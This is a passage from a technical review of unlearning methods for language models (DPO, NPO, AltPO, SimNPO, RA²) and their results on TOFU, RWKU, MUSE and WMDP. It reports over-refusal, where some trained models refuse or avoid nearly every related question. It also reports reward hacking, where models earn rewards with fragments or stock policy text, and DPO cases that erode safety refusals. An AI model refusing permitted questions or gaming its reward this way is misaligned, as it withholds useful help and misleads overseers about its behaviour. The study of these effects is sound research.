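- The refusal reward is the classifier's estimated probability that the reply is a refusal.

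Balbastre and colleagues then had a separate judge label replies to questions the models had not trained on. For the model with 3 billion parameters, the median shares across the ten targets were:

| Reward | Useful on the broader subject | Leaks facts about the target | Refuses or avoids the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden terms | 60% | 33% | 73% |
| Anti-refusal | 95% | 45% | 33% |
| Rubric | 98% | 2% | 83% |
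| Refusal | 7% | 0% | 100% |

A reply can be labelled both avoidant and useful, and avoidance includes changing the subject as well as declining to answer. Nearly all the rubric model's replies were useful, so its 83% avoidance rate does not mean that it usually declined to answer.

RWKU's forget scores barely reflect these differences. They fell by 0.32 with the forbidden-terms reward, 0.26 with the refusal reward and 0.22 with the anti-refusal reward, and also fell with the rubric. A developer who saw only these scores could not tell a model that discusses the wider subject from one that refuses nearly every question.

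Over-refusal can also appear when training does not explicitly reward refusal. Under the forbidden-terms reward, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters refused or avoided the topic in 98–99% of their replies, since refusing is an easy way to avoid every term on the list. The 7-billion-parameter model did so in only 18%, but half of its replies leaked facts.

This study also has the most direct evidence that learning to refuse shortens replies. During training, the forbidden-terms and refusal rewards generally led to shorter replies than the other two. The 3-billion-parameter model also scored lower for fluency on RWKU with the refusal reward (6.17) than with the anti-refusal reward (7.05). RWKU measures fluency on general instructions, so the shortening may have spread beyond the target, though repetition could also explain the gap. The study did not test whether ordinary rejection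 tuning has the same effect, but that method trains on equally short refusals.

The better behaviour was hard to reach without preparation. A model that always answers with the facts never produces the kind of reply the rubric rewards, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. When Balbastre and colleagues started from the unmodified models, training with the rubric reward worked for five of the ten targets at 0.5 billion parameters, two at 1.5 billion, one at 3 billion and none at 7 billion. The table shows results for models first trained briefly on examples of broad answers. After this preparation alone, between 55% and 98% of replies still leaked the facts.

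Some models earned the reward without the intended behaviour. With the refusal reward, the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes wrote short fragments related to the target, which the classifier classified as refusals. With the anti-refusal reward, some models trained without the preparation wrote stock text about AI policy, which the classifier classified as an answer but the separate judge labelled as refusal or avoidance.

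## Preference optimisation, with and without a preferred answer

Unlike rejection tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) directly lowers the probability of the original answer, in the same step that makes another answer more likely. Developers normally use DPO to teach a chatbot which of two replies people prefer. For unlearning, they have to choose a preferred alternative to the forget-set answer or train without one, as in negative preference optimisation (NPO).

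### The DPO loss

DPO compares the model with the reference model, a frozen copy made before unlearning. For an answer $a$ to a question $q$, let

$$\Delta(a) = \ln\frac{p(a\mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)}$$

be the change in the answer's log-probability since then. The unit is the nat, and a fall of one nat divides the probability by $e$, or about 2.7. If $a^+$ is the preferred answer and $a^-$ the rejected one, the loss in the form that Zhang and colleagues use is

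$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma(\beta m)\big], \qquad m = \Delta(a^+) - \Delta(a^-)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Both changes are zero at the start, so the loss starts at (ln 2)/β. It approaches zero as the gap $m$ grows.

The derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(\beta m))$, which gives the gradient

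$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla\ln p(a^+\mid q) - \nabla\ln p(a^-\mid q)\big)\Big], \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta m}}$$

Each step therefore combines ordinary training on the preferred answer with gradient ascent on the rejected one, and multiplies both by $w$. With β = 0.1, this weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when the gap reaches 20 nats and 0.007 at 50 nats. A larger β makes the weight shrink sooner. As in plain gradient ascent, the push on a token's logit still grows as the token becomes unlikely, but the weight shrinks enough to make the overall push smaller.

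### Refusals, inventions and alternatives

When the preferred answer is a refusal, DPO can make the model refuse questions far outside the forget set. Zhang and colleagues also applied DPO, with a retain term, to their TOFU-trained Llama 2 model. When they asked it who the first president of the United States was, it answered "I don't know that." They found that the model also refused too often after rejection tuning, although it did name George Washington in this example.

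The loss function alone does not explain the problem. In a small classification task, Zhang and colleagues used random labels as the preferred answers, and DPO with a retain term was about as stable as NPO over 2,000 steps. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, attribute the problem to using refusals as the preferred answers. A stock refusal is very different from anything the model would have said about an author's parents or awards, so training has to change the model more to make it likely. The refusal is also unrelated to the particular question, which may be why it spreads so easily to other questions.

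When the preferred answers are refusals, results depend heavily on the training settings. In *Distribution Preference Optimization*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran DPO with a retain term on the task of forgetting 20 TOFU authors and measured a model utility of 0.05, compared with 0.62 before unlearning. Mekala and colleagues got 0.59 on the same task with refusals. They had searched many settings for each method, which probably explains much of the difference.

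RWKU uses invented descriptions as the preferred texts for DPO. The model keeps talking about the subject, but it learns to write fluent falsehoods about a real person, such as that Stephen King's first novel was *Emma*. A person who asked for the deletion of their data might object to these falsehoods as much as to the original facts.

Mekala and colleagues try to avoid both problems with alternate preference optimisation (AltPO). They give the model each forget-set question with its answer and prompt it to write a plausible answer with different facts. They randomly sample five such answers per question and use them all as preferred answers in a DPO loss with a retain term. Training on several incompatible answers is meant to lower the model's confidence in any one of them. The answers are still false, and they suggest filtering out low-confidence replies.

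They also introduced a score called forget utility, because TOFU's own scores never check whether the model's answers to forget-set questions make sense. GPT-4o mini judges whether each answer is sensible and consistent with the question. An answer that changes the name of the person in the question fails. The table shows their results for Llama 2 after forgetting 20 authors:

| Training on the forget-set questions | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget utility |
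|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| DPO, refusal preferred | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary training on the alternatives | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary training on the alternatives, plus gradient ascent | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| AltPO without the rejected answer | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| AltPO, alternatives from a model that never saw the authors | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

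Learning new answers did not make the model forget the old ones. When training did not include a rejected answer, forget quality stayed far below the usual threshold of 0.05, because the true answers remained too likely compared with other false answers. Gradient ascent corrected this, but only about half of the model's answers were then sensible. The DPO loss gave the best combination of forgetting and sensible answers, which supports using a weight that shrinks during training.

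NPO's forget utility is less certain than the table suggests. Mekala and colleagues report 0.20 for the same task in their main results and do not explain the difference. Both figures are well below AltPO's, but the size of the gap is unclear.

Forget quality also varied with the number of alternatives per question. It was 0.06 with one, 0.10 with two, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. The average probability the model gave to its own answers fell from 0.87 with one alternative to 0.78 with five, compared with 0.89 for the retrained model.

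Mekala and colleagues add a privacy argument for sensible answers. If a model produces nonsense only when asked about a particular person, the nonsense suggests that a developer has unlearned that person's data. They scored the answers with a gibberish classifier and used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the scores with those for the retrained model. The p-value was 0.92 for AltPO and about 10⁻¹³ for NPO, so NPO's answers were easy to tell apart from the retrained model's.

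AltPO did less well in Qin and colleagues' tests. Their best of five runs on the 20-author task had a forget quality of 0.58 and a model utility of 0.56. When they asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the AltPO model answered that she usually writes in English, the fact it was supposed to forget. It also gave a wrong name for Jaime Vasquez, an author it was supposed to remember.

They argue that good preferred answers are hard to write because there are so many possible replies, and that methods such as AltPO need prompts designed for the particular data. Their own method, DiPO, uses preferred probabilities instead of preferred texts. At each position, it takes the logits $z$ and a list $m$ that keeps only the highest of them and sets the rest to zero. The preferred and rejected distributions are then

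$$\pi_{\text{preferred}} = \text{softmax}(z - \alpha m) \qquad \pi_{\text{rejected}} = \text{softmax}(z + \alpha m)$$

where α sets the strength of the change. Training moves the model towards the version in which its favourite tokens are less likely. For the retain set, the two distributions swap roles.

DiPO reached a forget quality of 0.86 on the 20-author task, with a model utility of 0.57. But the resulting model's answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa was that her newest works are in Chinese "unlike her earlier works written in English". Qin and colleagues count this as successful forgetting, although it also reveals the correct answer. On a set of BBC news articles, DiPO lowered the score for forgotten knowledge only from 62.9 to 53.2, while a retrained model scored 33.1.

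### When the preferred answer also becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall even if the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer's log-probability stays the same and the rejected one's falls by 50 nats, the gap is 50. If they fall by 5 and 55 nats, the gap is also 50, and with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.0067 in both cases. But a fall of 5 nats makes the preferred answer about 150 times less likely. The probability removed from both answers must go to other answers, and the loss doesn't constrain which ones.

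By 2024, several groups had noticed that preferred answers often lose probability during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this "likelihood displacement" and showed that it could defeat the purpose of the training. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on a single prompt, which required it to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. They first taught it the preferred token in the ordinary way, then ran DPO.

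Training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability moved to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

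This differs from the simplified model in Ren's work, where DPO's side effects on other tokens cancel when both answers follow the same words, because that model changes only each token's own weights. Real training also changes the features $h$ that the network computes from the text, which affect every token's logit. DPO moves these features in the direction of the preferred token's weights minus the rejected token's weights.

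Suppose each token has only one weight: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the feature in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. A step of size one lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, which widens the gap between them as intended, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1. This happens because the two negative words are so similar that the difference between their weights points towards the opposite meaning.

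For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the features over all positions of the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+\cdot H^- - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 answer pairs, with scores varying between groups. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these changes.

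They also tested a case where displacement could be dangerous. They had chat models write two replies to each unsafe request, then trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were already refusals. Training on these similar pairs moved probability to harmful replies. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 and from 80.5% to 54.8% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

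Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall. Adding an ordinary training loss on the preferred answers also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Developers working on unlearning could use the same remedies and also track the probability of the preferred answer separately instead of relying on the loss.

None of these experiments involved unlearning, where the effects may differ. AltPO's pairs are often similar, since each alternative answers the same question with different facts. The displaced probability does little harm if it goes to another invented answer, but the model still leaks the fact if it goes to a paraphrase of the true one. Mekala and colleagues' results suggest that it more often goes to invented answers on TOFU, but they did not measure where it went.

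### Dropping the preferred answer

Zhang and colleagues avoid the choice of a preferred answer by treating each forget-set answer as a rejected answer with no partner. They remove $\Delta(a^+)$ from the DPO loss and double the scale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\ln\sigma(-\beta\Delta(a))\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{p(a\mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

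The loss approaches zero as the answer's probability does, so it has a lower limit, unlike that of gradient ascent. Its gradient is gradient ascent's with a weight $W$ on each answer:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[W\,\nabla\ln p(a\mid q)\big], \qquad W = \frac{2\,p(a\mid q)^{\beta}}{p(a\mid q)^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)^{\beta}}$$

The doubled scale makes $W$ equal to 1 at the start, when the model and the reference model are identical.

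As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For small β, $\ln(1+e^{\beta\Delta})$ is approximately $\ln 2 + \beta\Delta/2$, so each answer's loss is approximately $(2/\beta)\ln 2 + \Delta(a)$. The first term is constant, and $\Delta(a)$ differs from the log-probability that gradient ascent lowers only by the fixed log-probability under the reference model. In this limit, the weight $W$ stays at 1 however unlikely the answer becomes.

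The table shows how the weight falls when β = 0.1. The last two columns divide the fall evenly among the tokens of a long and a short answer.

| The answer's probability has fallen by a factor of | $W$ | Probability per token, 50-token answer | Probability per token, 5-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 10⁵ | 0.48 | × 0.79 | × 0.1 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.18 | × 0.63 | × 0.01 |
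| 10²⁰ | 0.02 | × 0.40 | × 0.0001 |

In a 50-token answer, a 10¹⁰-fold drop in the answer's probability could mean that each token's probability fell from 0.95 to 0.60. The model might still give the same answer word for word under greedy decoding, even though the NPO weight would already have fallen by over four-fifths. In a five-token answer, each token would be a hundred times less likely by the time the weight had fallen this far. With the same β, NPO can therefore stop too early on long answers and behave much like gradient ascent on short ones.

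NPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, so it also suppresses the ordinary words around a fact. For any single answer, it pushes the model in the same direction as gradient ascent and changes only the strength. The squeezing effect therefore still applies, which is consistent with the paraphrased leaks that Li and colleagues found.

### How quickly the model drifts

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in logistic regression with two classes, NPO moves away from the original model far more slowly than gradient ascent. They measured this distance by the change in the model's scores on the forget set, which grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$ for gradient ascent and to the logarithm of $t$ for NPO. The proof assumes that there are no more forget-set examples than input dimensions, and that the examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so that a step on one hardly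 affects the others. It also assumes bounds on the size of the inputs and the starting parameters.

A simplified version of the argument shows where the logarithm comes from. Let $s$ be how far the score of a forget-set example has fallen. Gradient ascent lowers it at a roughly constant speed, which we can set to 1, so $s = t$. NPO multiplies this speed by a weight that shrinks roughly like $e^{-\beta s}$:

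$$\frac{ds}{dt} = e^{-\beta s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+\beta t)$$

With β = 0.1, NPO's fall is about 7 after 10 steps, 24 after 100 and 46 after 1,000, compared with 10, 100 and 1,000 for gradient ascent. NPO is almost as fast at first, then slows but never stops completely.

The theorem supports the claim that NPO gives a developer more time before the model drifts too far, but it does not show that NPO preserves fluency. Answers in a language model share grammar and vocabulary, so they are far from orthogonal, and much of the damage comes from the effect of one text on another. The proof also has no retain set.

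### NPO on TOFU

The TOFU experiments support this, at least when NPO has a retain term. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 for ten passes over the forget set and compared NPO with gradient ascent, rejection tuning and DPO. When the model had to forget two authors, some of the other methods also passed the forget-quality threshold of 0.05. With ten authors, only versions of NPO passed. With 20, only NPO with a retain term passed while preserving most of the model's utility. Its forget quality also levelled off after several passes instead of peaking and collapsing, so it mattered less when training stopped.

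The same method passed the threshold with 40 and 60 authors to forget. With 100 authors, its forget quality was about 0.001 until Zhang and colleagues gave the retain term five times the weight of the NPO term. With a weight of 12, it passed even with 180 of the 200 authors to forget, and model utility stayed above 0.55.

In the 20-author test, raising the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, but raising it to 5 lowered forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts, which is close to how a retrained model behaves. In Qin and colleagues' results on the same task, utility after NPO was 0.55 with a retain term and 0.07 without one.

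The sample answers are fluent but false. When asked for the occupations of Ji-Yeon Park's parents, the NPO model gave blacksmith for the father and midwife for the mother. The correct answers were occupational therapist and meteorologist. The reply also changed the author's name to Ji-Yeong, the kind of inconsistency that lowers forget utility. NPO can also produce loops. In Qin and colleagues' test, the model answered a question about an author's awards with a string of "nor" and "hopefully".

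### Removing the reference model

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), three of whom had helped to develop NPO, trace some of its faults to the reference model. They first object that the weight $W$ doesn't protect the model early in training. The model starts as a copy of the reference model, so $W$ stays close to 1 for most answers during the first pass over the forget set. NPO then acts much like gradient ascent, and they found that utility dropped sharply during this pass.

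They also object that NPO distributes its updates poorly among the answers. While $W$ is close to 1, an answer of 50 tokens contributes ten times as many token updates as one of five. When they split the forget set of ten TOFU authors by answer length, forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half and 0.58 for the shorter half. The weights started to favour short answers only later in training.

NPO also handles strongly memorised answers poorly. Suppose two answers now each have a probability of one in a million, but the first started at 0.9 and the second at 0.001. With β = 0.1, NPO gives the first a weight of 0.40 and the second 0.67. The answer the model originally knew better gets the smaller weight because its probability has fallen further. Fan and colleagues argue that such answers need more effort to unlearn, and they measured a forget quality close to zero on the strongly memorised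 part of the forget set.

Simply deleting the reference probability from $W$ would not work, since the weight would become constant and the method would be gradient ascent again. Their alternative, SimNPO, uses the average log-probability per token instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\ln\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|a|}\ln p(a\mid q) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

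Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens and γ is an optional margin, normally zero. If $g$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the weight on the gradient is

$$W' = \frac{1}{|a|}\cdot\frac{2g^{\beta}}{1+g^{\beta}}$$

With β = 2, the second factor is 0.95 when $g$ is 0.95, 0.4 when $g$ is 0.5 and 0.02 when $g$ is 0.1. An answer to which the model already gives a low probability is therefore pushed down only weakly from the first step onward, whereas NPO would start at full strength on it. The factor $1/|a|$ stops long answers from dominating.

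On the ten-author task, SimNPO had a forget quality of 0.99 and NPO 0.79, but their model utility was almost the same (0.58 and 0.57). Both considerably damaged knowledge of the other invented authors, on which SimNPO had a ROUGE score of 0.54 and NPO 0.47, compared with 0.97 for the retrained model. Fan and colleagues report that NPO sometimes repeated text in its answers, while SimNPO's answers were closer to the retrained model's.

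The difference was larger on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. After unlearning books, the score for knowledge the model should keep was 48.3 with SimNPO, 23.7 with NPO and 74.5 for a retrained model. SimNPO scored zero on knowledge of the forgotten books, while the retrained model scored 28.9, so SimNPO suppressed more than retraining would have. Removing the reference model makes better use of each training step, but SimNPO still has no target at which to stop.

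Fan and colleagues also trained the unlearned models again on a fifth of the TOFU forget set. SimNPO's forget quality declined more slowly than NPO's. NPO was especially vulnerable when the models relearned the shortest answers, which fits the claim that NPO had suppressed those answers less thoroughly.

### What training on rejected answers teaches

NPO tells the model only which answers to avoid, yet the model ends up giving some other answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, asked whether the training steers towards that answer throughout or reaches it by chance. They collected the answers that the fully trained model gave to questions outside the training data. They then went back to earlier stages of training and calculated

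$$\delta = \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the prediction loss on those final answers and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss used for training. A positive score means that the next training step would make the final answers more likely. Because gradients add up, the method can give separate scores to the preferred and rejected parts of DPO.

Wang and colleagues are partly replying to the work on likelihood displacement and squeezing. They object that tracking probabilities during DPO shows only the combined effect of the preferred and rejected answers, and that the effect of a single step may not last. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a standard set of preference pairs. For questions similar to the training data, the preferred answers accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final replies, and the rejected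 answers had no clear steering effect.

For questions from a different collection, the preferred answers at first moved the model towards its final replies and the rejected answers moved it away, but later in training this reversed. Removing the rejected part early on, or the preferred part later, made the final model's replies worse, so the opposing part seems to act as a useful restraint. These results limit how far one can generalise from a single step, but they do not contradict Razin and colleagues' finding that preferred answers can lose probability.

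Wang and colleagues tested NPO on the ten-author TOFU task, using the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They checked the score every ten steps over 70 steps, and it was positive each time. NPO thus pushed the models steadily towards their final answers, even though no one had specified those answers. Some positive scores were inevitable, because the training did produce the final answers, but they could have alternated with negative ones. The score does not measure the quality of the answers, so it could be just as positive if the model were moving steadily towards a paraphrase of the forgotten fact or a repeated word.

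## The methods compared on the same tests

RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, allows the closest comparison because Jin and colleagues used gradient ascent, rejection tuning, DPO and NPO to suppress the same models' knowledge of the same people.

### One person at a time

In the main experiment, Llama 3 was trained to forget one person at a time, and all its parameters could change. The table shows averages over 100 people. Factuality is the overlap with correct answers on TriviaQA, and truthfulness is accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions.

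| Method | Forget probes | Related facts | Factuality | Truthfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 | 36.8 | 705.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 | 35.9 | 705.1 |
| DPO | 41.9 | 55.2 | 25.8 | 31.5 | 725.9 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 | 34.9 | 712.2 |
| Rejection tuning | 33.1 | 67.4 | 59.3 | 34.9 | 588.1 |

Gradient ascent and DPO happened to reach the same forget score, so the table compares their side effects at the same level of forgetting. Gradient ascent left fluency and factuality almost unchanged. DPO did not lower fluency either, but it more than halved factuality and did three times as much harm to related facts. Jin and colleagues blame the invented texts that DPO uses as preferred examples, which reward the model for making things up about the person.

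Longer replies could explain part of DPO's drop in factuality, because that score penalises extra words. They cannot explain the drop on related facts, where the score measures only how much of the correct answer appears in the reply. More likely, the model learned to write fluent falsehoods and did so about other subjects too.

RWKU measures fluency on general instructions, so gradient ascent's score of 705.1 shows only that everyday replies stayed as varied as before. In the sample replies about the forgotten people, gradient ascent tended to produce a wrong answer, as DPO and NPO did. The unlearning was light and stopped well before the stage at which gradient ascent produces repetition such as "narr narr narr".

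Rejection tuning had the lowest fluency and the highest factuality, higher even than the untouched model. Shorter replies would explain both results, since shorter text has lower n-gram entropy and tends to score higher on factuality. Jin and colleagues suggest that training on "I don't know" may weaken the model's ability to write. Shorter replies are the more likely explanation because factuality rose, but there may also be some real damage.

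NPO had suppressed much more than gradient ascent, so their factuality scores of 41.2 and 52.5 are not directly comparable. The amount of training strongly affects these results. When Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, DPO scored 55.5 on factuality and 85.6 on related facts. But its forget score was still 69.5, so most of the damage had disappeared along with most of the forgetting.

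The choice of forget set also matters. Jin and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the people's Wikipedia pages instead of descriptions generated by the model. The forget score was almost the same, at 41.4, but the scores for related facts and factuality were each about ten points lower, at 68.1 and 41.9. The researchers suggest that the Wikipedia pages contain a lot of irrelevant knowledge, while the model's descriptions are closer to what it has memorised about the person.

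### Several people at once, and a second model

Gradient ascent looked much worse when Llama 3 had to forget a group of people at once. Jin and colleagues tried groups of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the model began to collapse at 30. DPO and NPO failed to suppress the targets without hurting the model's other abilities. Rejection tuning was the most stable method and had little effect on related facts.

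Rejection tuning's success did not carry over to Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. When that model had to forget one person at a time, rejection tuning lowered the forget score only from 51.8 to 51.7. Gradient ascent lowered it to 21.6, NPO to 23.8 and DPO to 26.6. Too little training is one plausible reason, since Yuan and colleagues also found that rejection tuning could produce near-total refusal or very little, depending on the settings. A method that barely changes a model will not damage it, so stability alone does not show that the method worked.

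DPO's loss of factuality did not appear on Phi-3 either. The model scored 15.1 before and after DPO, but it had shown little factual knowledge on this test to begin with. DPO still did the most harm to related facts, where the score fell from 58.3 to 40.1, while gradient ascent lowered it to 50.2. Fluency stayed between 691 and 705 for all four methods.

### Gibberish on TOFU

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* reports the share of forget-set questions that Llama 2 answered with gibberish after unlearning 20 of the invented TOFU authors. All training used LoRA. The last two columns give ROUGE scores on the forget set and on the other authors.

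| Model | Gibberish | Forgotten authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| NPO | 23.58% | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| DPO, refusal preferred | 0% | 0.03 | 0.80 |

Gradient ascent made every answer unreadable after a single pass over 400 question-answer pairs, even with LoRA, although it was harmless in RWKU's single-person test. LoRA limits the form of the change to the parameters, but a high enough learning rate can still make that change destructive.

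NPO made three passes, compared with one for gradient ascent, and trained only on forget-set answers, without a retain term. Its 23.58% is therefore weak evidence about the version with a retain term, which did well in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The gibberish also differs in the printed examples, where gradient ascent repeats a single token and NPO repeats a whole sentence about having "instilled a sense of discipline".

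The last row, which the paper labels "IDK", is DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, not rejection tuning. This experiment did not include rejection tuning, which would probably also produce little gibberish because it trains only on normal sentences.

A model can produce readable text and still be damaged. Gradient ascent with a retain term kept answers readable but cut the model's score by a third on the authors it was meant to retain. DPO preserved most of that score, but its refusals pushed the forget-set score far below that of the retrained model, which still predicts some words correctly.

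The paper's own method, DareU, trains a classifier to identify which author a text is about, then uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that the classifier does not link to a forgotten author. DareU produced 4.08% gibberish and scored 0.41 on the forgotten authors and 0.80 on the others, the best balance in the comparison. It took 471 seconds, compared with 31 for gradient ascent and 1,224 for retraining on this small data set.

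### Why studies disagree about gradient ascent with a retain term

The zero in the table is surprising, because other experiments found that gradient ascent ruins a model's writing even with a retain term. Peleg and colleagues counted 84.1% gibberish, and Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, counted 100%.

| Study | Material to forget | Questions in the test | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
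| *De-attribute to Forget* | 20 invented authors | About the forgotten authors | 0% |
| Peleg and colleagues | Four real topics, one after another | About the forgotten topics | 84.1% |
| Ling and colleagues | Hazardous biology and computer security | Harmless exam questions near those topics | 100% |

The experiments suppressed knowledge to different degrees. In *De-attribute to Forget*, the model's final forget-set score was slightly above the retrained model's. Ling and colleagues compared methods once accuracy on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, had fallen close to the 25% expected from guessing. A single pass that ends near the retrained model's score leaves more of the original model intact than training that continues until the model can no longer pick out correct answers.

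The retain sets also differ. The TOFU experiment used questions and answers in the same format as the forget set, so its retain term directly rewarded readable answers to similar questions. Ling and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which doesn't train the model to answer questions. Their measure counts empty and extremely short answers as degenerate, as well as repetitive ones.

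Even small changes to the retain set can have a large effect. When the researchers added 400 paraphrases of forget-set examples to the retain set in a further TOFU experiment, the ROUGE score of gradient ascent with a retain term fell to 0.10 on the retain set and 0.003 on the forget set. The reason is unclear. Zhao and colleagues' analysis of linear regression implies that retain data resembling the forget set should make training more stable, not less.

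Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. On Qwen3, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, the same method's average score on the other TOFU authors was 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across three runs, so a study with a single run could have found either moderate or severe damage.

### Harmless questions near the forgotten topic

Ling and colleagues looked for damage that ordinary tests can miss. They asked harmless questions in a context close to the forgotten material, for example by placing a WMDP question before an unrelated one from the MMLU exam. The table shows their results for Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The TruthfulQA scores are for written answers, whereas RWKU uses the multiple-choice version.

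| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question | TruthfulQA, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 | 34.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 27.0 | 25.6 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 27.6 | 50.8 | 27.1 | 0.0 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 | 34.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 | 35.7 |

Gradient ascent with a retain term preserved most of the model's MMLU score, but the model's written answers scored zero. RMU appeared to do little damage on ordinary questions, but the model's MMLU score fell close to chance when a hazardous question came first.

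Damage to fluency can be limited to certain contexts. In one example, the RMU model correctly answered chlorophyll when asked which pigment makes plants green, but replied "This is a saaaa" when the same question followed a note about a biosecurity review. The gradient ascent model produced strings of punctuation even without the note.

RA² is Ling and colleagues' attempt to avoid this. It stores 5,000 internal states from ordinary text as anchors, and moves each state $u$ from a forget-set text towards its nearest anchors $r_j$:

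$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \alpha_j\,\big(1-\cos(u,r_j)\big)\Big]$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to one and are larger for closer anchors. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction, so the loss falls as $u$ turns towards the anchors. A second term keeps the model's internal states on ordinary text close to those of the original model.

To test whether the direction mattered, they reversed the sign so that training pushed states away from the anchors. This barely changed the WMDP biology score (29.5 instead of 29.3) or the MMLU score (57.1 instead of 56.6). But when a WMDP question came before the MMLU question, reversing the sign lowered the MMLU score from 43.0 to 24.0. Two models can therefore suppress knowledge about equally well and get similar scores on the standard MMLU, even though one does much worse on harmless questions that follow a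 question about the suppressed topic.

Adding the anchors and the second term to gradient ascent raised its MMLU score from 36.9 to 57.0, while WMDP accuracy fell slightly further, from 31.6 to 28.4. Much of the harm from gradient ascent was therefore avoidable in this setting. At a similar level of forgetting, NPO alone scored 54.2 on MMLU, far above gradient ascent alone, so it had less to recover and gained less from the same addition.

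### Choosing an answer and writing one

NPO's good exam score may overstate how well the model still writes. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied twelve methods to Llama 3 and compared multiple-choice results with written answers. It used WMDP to test forgetting. The written tests of remaining abilities were the GSM8K mathematics problems and IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows instructions.

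NPO did about as well as RMU on multiple-choice tests of general ability but much worse on the written tests. In an example from WMDP, the NPO and RMU models both chose a wrong option, which counts as successful forgetting, but wrote nonsense when asked for a written answer. Fan and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests do not show how much methods in the gradient ascent family, in which they include NPO, can damage a model's writing.

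DPO with refusals as the preferred answers had no clear advantage over NPO on MMLU, but its scores on the written tests stayed close to the original model's. Rejection tuning with answer preservation kept much less of the model's general ability. Fan and colleagues think its loss forces up the probability of refusals too strictly.

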